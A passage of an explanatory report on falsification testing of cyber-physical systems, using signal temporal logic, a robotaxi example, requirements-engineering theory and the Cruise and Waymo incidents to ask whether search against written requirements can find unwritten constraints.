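# Can falsification search discover constraints that were never written into the specification?

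## What falsification search does and what it takes as given

Falsification search is a method for testing software-controlled machines such as cars, aircraft and pacemakers. Researchers call these machines cyber-physical systems because their software and physical processes affect each other. Engineers write down a requirement and build a simulation of the machine, then an optimisation algorithm runs the simulation repeatedly with different inputs until a run breaks the requirement. The method finds violations of written requirements. Whether it or a related method can also find violations of requirements nobody wrote is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the search does and what people give it beforehand.

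### Systems, inputs and traces

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) treats the system under test as a function that turns an input into an output. The input space is the set of inputs that the tester allows. In one of the paper's test cases, a car's automatic transmission, an input consists of two curves over 30 seconds, one for throttle position (between 0 and 100) and one for brake (between 0 and 325). In another, the ground-collision avoidance system of a fighter jet, an input is three numbers, the jet's roll, pitch and yaw at the start, and the output is its altitude over the next 15 seconds. A simulator computes the function, and is usually a program in Python or in Simulink, a widely used engineering package. A trace is the record of one run over time.

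Testing self-driving cars requires a larger simulation. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) model the car itself, its camera, lidar and radar, and the roads, buildings, pedestrians and other vehicles around it. An input can include starting positions, constants such as the light intensity, and signals that vary during the run. In their simplest example, one car runs an adaptive cruise control whose workings the tester cannot see, and the tester chooses the other car's acceleration and driving mode (normal or sport) at 201 points in time. In the trace they plot, the cruise-controlled car hits the other car after about four time units.

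No algorithm can search over every possible curve, so testers describe each curve by a few control points and interpolate between them. With seven throttle values and three brake values, the transmission problem becomes a search over ten numbers. Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* that using fewer control points makes the search easier but may exclude the only inputs that would have broken the requirement.

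This report uses an invented case as its running example. A company tests a robotaxi in a simulated town, in runs of 60 seconds. The search chooses four numbers: when a cyclist pulls out, how fast the cyclist rides, when the car ahead brakes, and how hard it brakes. The route crosses a railway line. The company has written only one requirement, that the gap between the taxi and any other road user always exceeds 1 metre. The people who built the taxi would also object as soon as they saw it stop on the railway crossing, but nobody wrote a rule against that, and the gap requirement does not imply one. The rule against stopping there is an example of one of several kinds of unwritten constraint.

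### Turning a requirement into a number

A search algorithm needs the requirement in a form that a computer can evaluate. The usual choice is signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its building blocks are comparisons such as "gap > 1". The logical words *not*, *and* and *or* join them, and operators with a time window say when they must hold. The two operators that matter most are $G$ ("globally", meaning always) and $F$ ("eventually", meaning at least once). The robotaxi's requirement is

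$$G_{[0,60]}(\text{gap} > 1)$$

or in words: at every moment from 0 to 60 seconds, the gap exceeds 1 metre. A requirement that the taxi should get somewhere would use the other operator, as in $F_{[0,60]}(\text{distance to destination} < 5)$. Operators also nest. One benchmark about five cars in a line has the formula $G_{[0,70]}F_{[0,30]}(y_5 - y_4 \geq 15)$: at every moment of the first 70 seconds, some moment within the following 30 must come at which the fifth car's position exceeds the fourth's by at least 15.

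A formula is true or false of a trace, but STL has a second reading that gives a number, the robustness. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules. Write $\rho(\varphi, t)$ for the robustness of formula $\varphi$ at time $t$. Then:

- for a comparison $x > c$, it is the margin $x(t) - c$;
- for "not $\varphi$", it is $-\rho(\varphi, t)$;
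- for "$\varphi$ and $\psi$", it is the smaller of the two values;
- for $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$, it is the lowest value of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ for $t'$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$;
- for $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$, it is the highest value over the same window.

So an "always" requirement scores as well as its worst moment, and an "eventually" requirement as well as its best. A positive result means that the trace satisfies the formula and a negative one that it violates it. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats exactly zero as inconclusive. (Peltomäki and Porres rescale the number to lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for a violation, which changes the bookkeeping and little else.)

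Suppose that in one run the robotaxi's gap, sampled every 15 seconds, is 8.0, 4.2, 1.8, 3.5 and 6.0 metres. Subtracting the 1-metre minimum from each gives margins of 7.0, 3.2, 0.8, 2.5 and 5.0 metres. The robustness is the lowest margin, +0.8, so the trace is safe by 80 centimetres. In another run the gaps are 8.0, 3.1, 0.7, 2.9 and 6.0 metres. The lowest margin is 0.7 − 1, so the robustness is −0.3 and the trace is a counterexample. A real monitor would do the same arithmetic on far more samples.

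Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through two traces from the transmission benchmark, where the requirement is that speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Full throttle throughout takes the car to about 120.2 by the end of the window, which gives a robustness of −0.21. Releasing the throttle after the first three control points instead gives a peak speed of 119.6 within the window and a robustness of +0.42. In this second trace, the car exceeds 120 shortly after the window closes, but the trace still passes because the formula covers only the first 20 seconds.

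### The loop

Once each trace has a robustness score, testing becomes a minimisation problem where the goal is to find an allowed input whose trace scores below zero. The flowchart in Ramezani and colleagues can be summarised in four steps.

1. An optimiser proposes values for the input numbers.
2. The input generator turns them into signals, and the simulator runs the system on them and returns a trace.
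3. A monitor computes the trace's robustness.
4. If the robustness is negative, the search stops with a counterexample. If not, the optimiser uses the scores so far to make another proposal, until it succeeds or the budget of simulations runs out.

In the robotaxi's case, the first proposal might have the cyclist pull out at second 20, for a score of +3.2. Moving that to second 24 lowers the score to +0.8. Both runs pass, so a pass-or-fail verdict would not help the optimiser choose between them. The robustness score shows that the later start came closer to failing, so the optimiser searches further in that direction, perhaps with the car ahead braking harder, until a run fails with a score of −0.3.

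Real scores do not fall this smoothly, because the nested minimums and maximums put kinks in the function and the simulator adds jumps. A search that steadily lowers the score can also get stuck in a local minimum above zero. Most tools therefore use methods that need no derivatives. Because a single simulator run may take hours, some tools first search a fast statistical approximation of the simulator.

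Much of this work uses one of two toolboxes, S-TaLiRo (also available in Python as Ψ-TaLiRo) and Breach. Both attach a robustness monitor and a choice of optimisers to a simulation model, and many newer tools build on one of them. Tuncali and colleagues released their driving framework as an add-on to S-TaLiRo.

Researchers have recently begun using language models as optimisers too. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' system gives a language model the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the recent history of scores, and the model proposes the next input. On six of 21 benchmark requirements, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run. A purely numerical method could hardly do that, since it starts with no information. The language model can infer that more "throttle" probably means more "speed". (The benchmarks have been public for years, so memory of published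 solutions may also help.) The model uses this background knowledge to propose inputs, but the STL monitor still decides whether a run passes. A run that a sensible person would find alarming therefore passes if its robustness is positive.

### A competition with the questions set in advance

The developers of these tools compare them every year in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition on verifying systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which eight tools took part. The benchmarks were a synthetic set and seven engineering models, including the transmission, the jet, a pacemaker and a steam condenser. Each tool attempted each requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt, though not every team covered every benchmark.

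The report declares no winner, and the uneven results justify that. On the transmission's speed limit, with inputs in a fixed format, random sampling never found a counterexample. Ψ-TaLiRo found a counterexample in five of ten runs, after about 1,130 simulations on average, although it had to split its budget across all the transmission's requirements. GLLMPro, a newcomer that relies on a language model, needed one simulation each time. But on another transmission requirement, which tests how long the car stays in fourth gear, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 48.

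Participants in the ARCH-COMP competition agree on the benchmarks beforehand, and the report prints every requirement as an STL formula. A tool gets no credit for finding a fault outside those requirements. Some of the formulas were designed mainly to challenge the tools. Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024) say in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* that the organisers chose the transmission's parameters to be "somewhat difficult" and constructed the five-car properties artificially, to study how complex formulas affect the search. This is a sensible way to compare optimisers, but it doesn't test whether a set of requirements is complete.

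*Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (Formica, George and colleagues, 2025) describes a steam condenser model with 173 blocks and four outputs: steam temperature, steam pressure, cooling-water flow and absorbed heat. The competition's only requirement for this model is that the pressure should lie between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The other three outputs have no limits, and neither does the pressure during the first 30 seconds. For illustration, Formica and colleagues devised two more requirements themselves, a ceiling on pressure at all times and a floor on temperature once the steam flow has stayed high for five seconds. They also note that temporal-logic specifications are hard to write even for expert logicians, which is one reason written lists of requirements tend to be short.

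### What a failed search shows

A counterexample is solid evidence because anyone can feed the input back into the simulator and watch the requirement fail. But if 1,500 simulations produce no violation, the tester has learnt only that this optimiser, with these control points and this budget, did not find one.

In the 2026 competition, none of the tools that reported results on the steam condenser found a counterexample, although counterexamples exist. Ramezani and colleagues report that an earlier study found one by other means, a periodic input that switches between the two ends of the allowed range. Once testers let the search generate pulses of that shape, it could falsify the condenser too. In the 2025 competition, whose results Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, the tool FReaK found a counterexample in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average, but it did not enter in 2026.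 A reader who saw only the 2026 table might well conclude that the condenser was safe.

Some tools estimate how much of the input space leads to violations. Part-X, an algorithm within Ψ-TaLiRo, gives this estimate with a 95% confidence interval. This helps, but violations can exist even when the estimated share is close to zero. For a requirement that the five cars keep their distance from one another, with inputs in the fixed format, Part-X found counterexamples in all ten runs, yet both ends of the interval it reported were printed as zero.

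No algorithm can decide, for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching, whether the system ever reaches a forbidden state. Such systems can store numbers in their continuous variables and branch on them, which is enough to imitate any computer program. An algorithm that always decided the question would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Proofs are still possible for particular systems, but Ramezani and colleagues point out that many large industrial systems have no formal model that a proof tool could take as input, and engineers have a simulator instead.

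### The oracle problem

All of these limits concern finding a violation of a known rule. A separate problem is deciding whether the behaviour in a trace is correct. Software testers call whatever makes that decision an oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, observes that nearly four decades of research had produced many advances in generating test inputs, but that none of them addressed how to check the resulting outputs. Falsification search likewise concentrates on choosing inputs and takes the oracle as given, in the form of an STL formula.

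Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups. The counts show how research effort was divided among the groups.

| Kind of oracle | What decides | Publications | In the robotaxi's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification | 317 | The formula for the 1-metre gap |
| Derived | Something built from other material, such as an earlier version, documentation or rules inferred from past runs | 245 | Last month's software, run on the same inputs |
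| Implicit | Faults that are obvious in any program | 76 | The route planner crashes |
| Human | A person, where no automatic oracle exists | 56 | An engineer watches the replay |

The category that receives the least effort is the one testers most often depend on. According to Barr and colleagues, most testing in industry has no formal specification or automatic check, so somebody has to inspect the behaviour by hand. They describe this person as the final source of information when other sources fall short, since a person may know about informal expectations and norms that no document contains.

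Their formal definitions also let us describe the railway crossing precisely. They imagine a "ground truth", an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and they call a real oracle sound if the ideal one would also accept everything it accepts. Suppose the robotaxi stops on the rails with the nearest car 3 metres away, and nothing comes closer during the run. The gap formula accepts that trace with a robustness of +2, but the engineers would reject it. The formula is therefore an unsound oracle for what the engineers want, and a faster optimiser would not make it sound.

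## What counts as an unwritten constraint, and as discovering one

An engineer who objects to a robotaxi stopped on a railway crossing is applying a rule that isn't in the written requirement. Many other rules aren't in it either, and most of them are pointless, so the definition of an unwritten constraint should cover only the ones that matter.

In this report, a specification is the set of requirements that people have written down for a system and check in testing. A constraint is any condition that sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A constraint $C$ is unwritten, relative to a specification $W$, if two things are true:

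- some trace that could really occur satisfies every requirement in $W$ and violates $C$;
- the people concerned hold $C$, or would hold it on seeing a violation.

The first condition excludes rules that already follow from the written ones. "Never touch a cyclist" isn't in the robotaxi's specification, but any trace that breaks it also breaks the 1-metre gap requirement. The second condition excludes arbitrary rules. "Never pass the same blue house twice" is also missing from the specification, but nobody would object if the robotaxi broke it.

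Both conditions require some judgement. "Seeing a violation" has to mean seeing it with an accurate account of what happened, because a replay can look alarming until somebody explains it. "The people concerned" might be the engineers, the passengers or everyone on the street, and these groups may want different things.

### Where the gap lies

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers in requirements engineering (the study of how to establish what a system should do), worked out how such gaps arise. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three kinds of statement. The requirement, $R$, is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The domain knowledge, $E$, consists of facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the software does. The third, $S$, describes what the software does at its boundary with the world. They call $S$ the specification,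 a narrower use of the word than this report's, so it appears here as the "machine specification". The design is adequate if

$$E, S \vdash R$$

which means that the requirement follows logically from the domain knowledge and the machine specification together.

Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, and wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. The software cannot detect people entering. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the mechanism. So the designers need facts about turnstiles: every entry follows a push of its own, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The machine specification then tells the software to keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins. This gives

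$$\text{entries} \leq \text{pushes} \leq \text{coins}$$

The left-hand inequality comes from the domain knowledge and the right-hand one from the machine specification. Together they ensure that entries never exceed payments, as the customer wants.

Zave writes that the framework, which the pair set out in full in 1997, makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements work is complete. But a proof of $E, S \vdash R$ covers only what the designers wrote into $E$, $S$ and $R$. If a teenager vaults the barrier, he enters without pushing, so part of the domain knowledge was false, and the requirement fails even though the software met its machine specification. If the barrier traps a child's arm, the domain knowledge can be true, the software correct and both of the customer's wishes satisfied. The fault is then in $R$, which omits something everyone at the zoo would care about.

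A falsification tool has both weaknesses. Its simulator reflects someone's beliefs about the surroundings, and its formula expresses only the part of $R$ that someone wrote down. If the simulated visitors never jump, no search in that simulator will find the case of the teenager who jumps.

A constraint can also be left out before anyone writes a formula, when the vocabulary is chosen. Jackson and Zave first list the events that their descriptions may mention: pushes, entries, coins, locks and unlocks. A rule about trapped arms can't be expressed in those terms. The robotaxi has the same problem, because its formula uses a signal for the gap, but the company never defined one for being on the railway crossing. Programmers are badly placed to notice such omissions, because a specification, as *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes it, should let them build the machine without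 knowing anything more about its environment.

### Kinds of unwritten constraint

Some constraints are missing from the specification but written down elsewhere. Traffic codes commonly ban stopping on a railway crossing, so the robotaxi company could have found its missing rule by reading one. An engineer would still have to turn the rule into conditions on speed, position and time, because traffic codes are written for human drivers and use words such as "safe" and "reasonable".

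Tacit knowledge is harder to collect, because the people who have it don't think to mention it. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011), in *Unknown knowns*, name it after the category missing from Donald Rumsfeld's list of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Jackson and Zave's turnstile customer, for example, doesn't want payments and entries to alternate, one coin and then one visitor, because that would inconvenience teachers in charge of groups of children. A designer might well assume that they should. Even when asked, users may be unable to state some needs until they see a prototype that fails to meet them, as Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) observe in *Autonomics*, a paper on engineering autonomous systems.

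Assumptions about a system's surroundings often go unrecorded because they have always held. The turnstile's software may wait up to 760 milliseconds before locking the barrier because a hydraulic damper guarantees at least that much time between pushes. If the damper were worn, a second visitor could slip in behind a paying one even though the software still met its machine specification. It then turns out that the zoo wants the software not to carry on as if the damper still worked.

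Other constraints matter to people whom nobody consulted. Harel and colleagues imagine a small delivery vehicle in a factory yard that splashes passers-by when it crosses a puddle, startles people by appearing silently beside them, or repeats its route so precisely that it wears out the grass. The passers-by and the gardener care about these effects, though the factory that ordered the vehicle may not. The framework offers them little protection because a requirement expresses the customer's desires, as defined in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper. If pedestrians are not customers, even a perfect proof that the vehicle meets its requirements can leave out their interests.

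Finally, in some situations nobody has decided what the system should do. For example, a passenger may urgently ask to get out where there is no safe place to stop. Harel and colleagues doubt that the people responsible for an autonomous vehicle could prescribe in advance how it should weigh a critical delivery against a safety risk. They note that courts often argue at length over whether one person's decision in one situation was negligent.

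These kinds overlap. The rule about the crossing is in the traffic code, most drivers know it without thinking, and it matters greatly to the train's passengers, whom the taxi company never asked. The distinctions are useful mainly because the remedies differ. A company can read the law, interview its experts, check its assumptions or consult the neighbours. If a matter is undecided, the company has to decide it, which raises the question of whether there was anything to discover.

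### Discovered or made?

Legal philosophers have argued over a similar question. H. L. A. Hart held that legal rules have a settled core and an unsettled fringe, and that judges have to choose when a case falls in the fringe. Ronald Dworkin replied that even in hard cases judges should look for the answer that best fits the law as a whole, so they find the answer rather than invent it.

Investigators can make the dispute more practical for test traces by showing a trace to several informed people separately, varying the order of the cases and the wording of the description, and checking whether the verdicts stay the same. If nearly everyone objects, and says the behaviour would have been just as wrong last year, they already held that commitment and the trace revealed it. This can fairly be called a discovery, even if none of them had ever put the rule into words.

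If the reviewers' verdicts split, or depend on which case they saw first, the reviewers did not already share a constraint. For example, half may think the taxi should let the passenger out at once, and half may think it should drive on to a safer spot. Whoever then settles the matter makes a new rule. The search has usefully found a question that somebody ought to answer, but it has not discovered a constraint in the sense defined above. Agreement is also limited evidence of a shared constraint, since ten engineers from one company may agree with each other but disagree with local cyclists.

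### Four steps to a discovery

Discovering an unwritten constraint through testing takes four steps:

- **Reach:** a run produces a trace that violates the constraint.
- **Flag:** a person or a program singles that trace out from the rest.
- **Recognise:** a person, or something that stands in for human judgement, decides that the behaviour is wrong.
- **State:** somebody turns the verdict on one trace into a general rule.

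Any of these steps can succeed while the next one fails. Suppose the robotaxi's search makes 1,500 runs, and run 700 is the stop on the rails that scored +2. The search has reached a violation, but the optimiser moves on to inputs with lower scores and nobody ever looks at run 700.

If we add a filter that lists every run in which the taxi stands still for more than ten seconds, the list includes run 700 along with dozens of runs in which the taxi waits at a red light. The replay tool draws lanes and vehicles but no rails, so the reviewer sees a taxi in a queue and marks run 700 as harmless.

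With the rails drawn in, the reviewer objects at once, but she still has to say what the rule is. She might write

$$G_{[0,60]}(\text{on crossing} \rightarrow \text{speed} > 0)$$

meaning that whenever the taxi is on the crossing, it must be moving. A taxi that creeps over the rails at a tenth of walking pace satisfies this formula. What she wants is probably a rule about entering, such as not driving onto the crossing until there is room on the far side. The bad trace violates both rules and cannot tell her which one she means. Harel and colleagues note a related difficulty: it isn't even clear how to write a formal trouble ticket for a pattern that a person has noticed and the specification never mentioned.

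They also write that capturing unexpected behaviour by program would appear to be impossible without an adequate specification of what is unexpected. Yet they call for tools that extract from event logs or video any behaviour that the specification neither requires, forbids nor allows. The two positions are compatible if such a tool only flags behaviour, because a program can check that a behaviour is absent from a list without assessing whether it is bad.

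The steps don't have to come in this order. A lawyer who reads the traffic code can state the rule about crossings before anyone has run a simulation. But a testing method would have to carry out all four steps to discover a constraint by itself. A method that does less may still be valuable if somebody supplies the missing steps.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later filed reports from two investigations with California's utilities regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

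Cruise had specified what its cars should do after a collision. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a subsystem that detects the collision and chooses a response. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is, depending on what it hit, where the impact was and how severe the collision seemed.

Exponent reconstructed how the choice went wrong. Just before the impact, the woman was lying on the ground, and only her raised leg was visible to the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software inferred the point of impact from its latest tracking data, placed her beside the car and registered a side collision. That called for a stop in the outermost lane rather than the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so it set off again.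 It reached 7.7 mph before a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels triggered an immediate stop.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the program apparently met its machine specification, but the domain knowledge was false. The tracking data did not show where the woman was, and the map did not show where the lane ended.

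It is less obvious whether the taxi broke an unwritten constraint. Cruise wrote that pulling over was not the response it wanted, and its design already called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, so part of the constraint was written down. But that rule, unlike a human driver's, depended on which side of the car took the impact. Exponent observed that an attentive driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The corresponding constraint for a robotaxi might be "after hitting a person, do not move until you know where that person is". Neither the recall report nor the public version of Exponent's analysis contains such a rule. However, parts of the collision protocol are blacked out in the public version, and if Cruise had that rule internally, the taxi violated a written requirement.

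Cruise's systems automatically flagged the car's video as high priority because there had been a collision, but recognising what had happened took most of the night. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the taxi had stopped, but his observations did not reach the company's leaders in time. At 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash, Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from technical data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, and told his colleagues.

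Later that morning, a Cruise vice-president watched the 45-second video with the San Francisco mayor's transport adviser, over a poor internet connection. The dragging is visible in one of the nine camera views. The vice-president told investigators that she noticed the car move again but not the dragging. Even people who knew the facts did not necessarily treat the movement as a failure. Talking points for a meeting with federal regulators that day included the line that Cruise had "not identified a fault in AV response".

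Cruise responded by updating its collision software, and wrote that the taxi would have stayed still with the update. The company did not publish the general condition under which the new software keeps a car stationary, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers stated a broad rule or fixed a narrow case.

Before the recall, Cruise spent about three weeks going through old driving data and running simulations to see when the problem could recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen this way once every 10 to 100 million miles. Simulation was useful then because people knew what to look for. They could not have learned this from the robotaxi's gap requirement, because its robustness depends only on the worst moment of the run. Once the gap falls to zero, the score is −1 whether the car then stays still or drags someone.

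### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Videos on social media showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

According to Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars' rule for dark traffic lights is to treat them as four-way stops, and they occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion.

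This can happen quickly. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute, and after an hour 300 requests are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes.

Each car was taking a precaution that causes little trouble on an ordinary day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and it reports that they worked in smaller outages. The design depended on an assumption about the surroundings, that requests would be rare enough for someone to answer them promptly. The cars also violated a norm held by the people stuck behind them, that a vehicle shouldn't block the street while it waits for advice, least of all in an emergency.

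Whether a violation can be detected depends on what the trace includes. A trace of a single taxi shows a car that stops, switches on its hazard lights and waits. This behaviour looks harmless, and with a gap of more than 1 metre it meets the robotaxi's requirement. The violation is visible only in a trace that includes the rest of the fleet, the queue of requests and the traffic behind. A simulation of one taxi whose operator always answers within five seconds cannot produce the violation, however many times it runs.

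People in the street noticed the problem before any published test revealed it. Waymo paused the service while the outage continued. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the company said the following Tuesday that it would give its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and revise its emergency procedures.

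These are changes to the system, and Waymo did not publish a constraint to go with them. One possible constraint is that no car may block a junction for more than a set number of seconds while it waits for an answer. Another is that the fleet must never produce more requests than the staff can handle. Waymo may already have had an internal limit on response times, in which case the outage broke a written requirement. The remedy also involves a trade-off that may not have been settled beforehand. Cars that hesitate less will block fewer streets but make more decisions at dark junctions without checking with staff.

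### Unknown scenarios and unknown requirements

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers failures of this general kind. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has malfunctioned, for instance because a sensor cannot cope with some situation. It classifies the scenarios a vehicle might meet by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

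| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cyclist pulls out well ahead of the robotaxi | A cyclist pulls out as the car ahead brakes hard |
| **Unknown** | A carnival procession passes and the taxi waits | Low sun reflected off wet rails hides a cyclist from the cameras |

The examples are invented. Developers who follow the standard try to shrink both hazardous areas. They change the design, or restrict where the vehicle may drive, until the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They look for unknown ones through road tests and simulation, and each one they find becomes a known scenario they can work on. Falsification search suits this job well. Even if nobody anticipated the reflected sun, the gap formula returns a negative number once the search simulates it and the taxi gets within a metre of the cyclist.

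An unknown requirement is a different problem. The robotaxi's engineers may know that traffic queues across the railway line every weekday at five, and may have simulated it a hundred times. If their only criterion is the gap, they will classify the scenario as known and not hazardous, and more runs will lead to the same mistake.

The standard counts an incomplete specification among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour, but someone still has to notice that a scenario is hazardous before it can be classified correctly. The standard concerns harm to people, so it doesn't cover worn grass or splashed pedestrians, and it covers a blocked street only if the delay puts someone in danger.

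Cruise and Waymo faced different mixtures of the two problems. In Cruise's case, another car threw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. That scenario is rare, but almost anyone would immediately agree that the robotaxi should not then drag her. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights and had met them in smaller outages, but it had not prepared for so many of them. It is also much harder to decide how long a cautious car may hold up a city's traffic.

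## Why search against written requirements is blind to unwritten ones

The search never reported the robotaxi's stop on the railway crossing, and the reason fits in three lines:

1. The search reports a trace only if the trace violates the written requirement.
2. Some traces satisfy the written requirement and violate an unwritten constraint.
3. So the search reports none of those traces.

In symbols, let $\rho_W(\tau)$ be the robustness of trace $\tau$ against the specification $W$, and let $C$ be the unwritten constraint. The traces in question form the set

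$$H = \{\tau : \rho_W(\tau) > 0 \text{ and } \tau \text{ violates } C\}$$

The search reports only traces with $\rho_W(\tau) < 0$. Every trace in $H$ has $\rho_W(\tau) > 0$, so none appears in the results, however many runs the company pays for.

*Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022) presents ATheNA, a testing tool for Simulink models. ATheNA returns either a test that breaks the requirement or a notice that it found no failure within its search budget. It has no output for a run that satisfies the requirement but behaves oddly.

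Line 2 is true of any unwritten constraint by definition, so we need evidence on whether working software breaks such constraints. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, against 24 Chinese traffic laws in a simulator. Apollo broke 14 of them. Both versions broke the rules on turn signals, and those violations involved no accidents, so a tester whose only requirement was "no collisions" would have passed those runs.

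The traffic laws are unwritten constraints relative to that requirement. Sun and colleagues could detect the violations because they had first translated the laws into temporal logic, which meant settling points that the law leaves open. For example, one article lets a car that has crossed the stop line continue at a yellow light but does not specify how promptly it must move, so they chose two time steps.

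### How the score steers the search

The three-line argument is about what the search reports. A stronger claim is that the optimiser may steer away from unwritten violations, so the search produces fewer of them.

Suppose the robotaxi stands on the crossing 3 metres behind a van, for a robustness of +2. In another run it clears the crossing and stops 1.4 metres behind a parked lorry, for +0.4. The optimiser varies the inputs of the lorry run next because its robustness is lower. After a few rounds, it may no longer try inputs that leave the taxi on the rails.

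*DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a driving tester that makes this selection explicit. In each cycle it adds a road user or a puddle to the scene, simulates several variations, and keeps the one with the lowest score for the next cycle. The score is

$$-(\text{hard accelerations} + \text{hard brakings} + \text{hard turns} + \text{oversteers} + \text{understeers} + c/d)$$

where $d$ is the smallest distance to anyone else and $c$ is a weight that the tester sets. Take $c = 1$. A taxi that rolls gently to a halt on the rails, 3 metres behind the van, scores about −0.33. A taxi that brakes hard in four frames of the simulation and stops 1 metre short of a car scores −5. The tool keeps the second scenario and drops the first.

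The tool has a separate check for a car that stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason such as a red light, because other cars might crash into it. But a taxi that sits on the rails for 40 seconds passes that check, and the robotaxi could never fail it because its runs lasted only 60 seconds.

The choice of score affects even which of the intended violations a search finds. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) tests driving systems by searching first for conflicts between road users, instead of near-collisions, and then trying to turn those conflicts into crashes. On a straight road it found up to 12 distinct types of collision, compared with six for AV-Fuzzer and ten for MOSAT, two earlier tools. The second stage may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that a narrower score had left some types of crash unexplored. If a score can steer a search away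 from crashes it is meant to find, it could plausibly also steer it away from violations it doesn't measure.

Steering the search can also help. Heavy traffic brings vehicles close together and also strands taxis on railway crossings, so a search for small gaps between vehicles may also find stranded taxis. The mathematics doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the stronger claim holds for some systems but not others.

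### Violations that sit in the log

If the company stores every run, the stop on the crossing is in the log even though the search never reported it. Reaching a violation without flagging it seems to be common. Sun and colleagues identified 82 possible ways of violating their traffic laws and compared their guided search with randomly generated tests. Across six combinations of scenario and software version, the random tests covered between about 15 and 24 of the 82 on average, and the guided search between about 16 and 25. Even random tests therefore broke the law in many different ways, but the researchers knew this only because they had 82 formulas to check the runs against.

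A longer log is more likely to contain failures that the search was not looking for. Suppose one random run in 500 strands the taxi on the rails. After 1,500 independent runs, the chance that the log contains at least one such stop is $1 - 0.998^{1500}$, or about 95%. But most tools stop at the first counterexample, and if the search finds a violation of the gap requirement after 20 runs, the chance is only about 4%. A more efficient optimiser therefore leaves a shorter log, and the company is less likely to discover the stranding by accident.

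Each run can also end too early. *DriveFuzz* logs the vehicle's states for later inspection, but it ends the simulation as soon as it detects misbehaviour, including any collision. In the Cruise crash, the taxi dragged the pedestrian after the collision. A simulator that stops at impact cannot produce a trace of the dragging, so the search would fail to reach the violation as well as fail to flag it.

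Some violations can't occur in the simulator. Sun and colleagues could express the law that a car's doors must be closed while it drives, but could not test it because the driving software had no door sensor. They also could not test the rules for arrow-shaped traffic lights because the simulator had no such lights.

Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, who wrote a standard software testing textbook, list four conditions for observing a failure, which *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) summarises. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must corrupt the program's state, the corruption must spread to the final state, and the tester must be able to observe the part that is wrong. A violation that the search reaches but the check misses fails the last condition, which they call revealability. In the robotaxi's case, the wrong part of the trace is the taxi's position, but the automatic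 check reads only the gap.

### Counterexamples that break two rules at once

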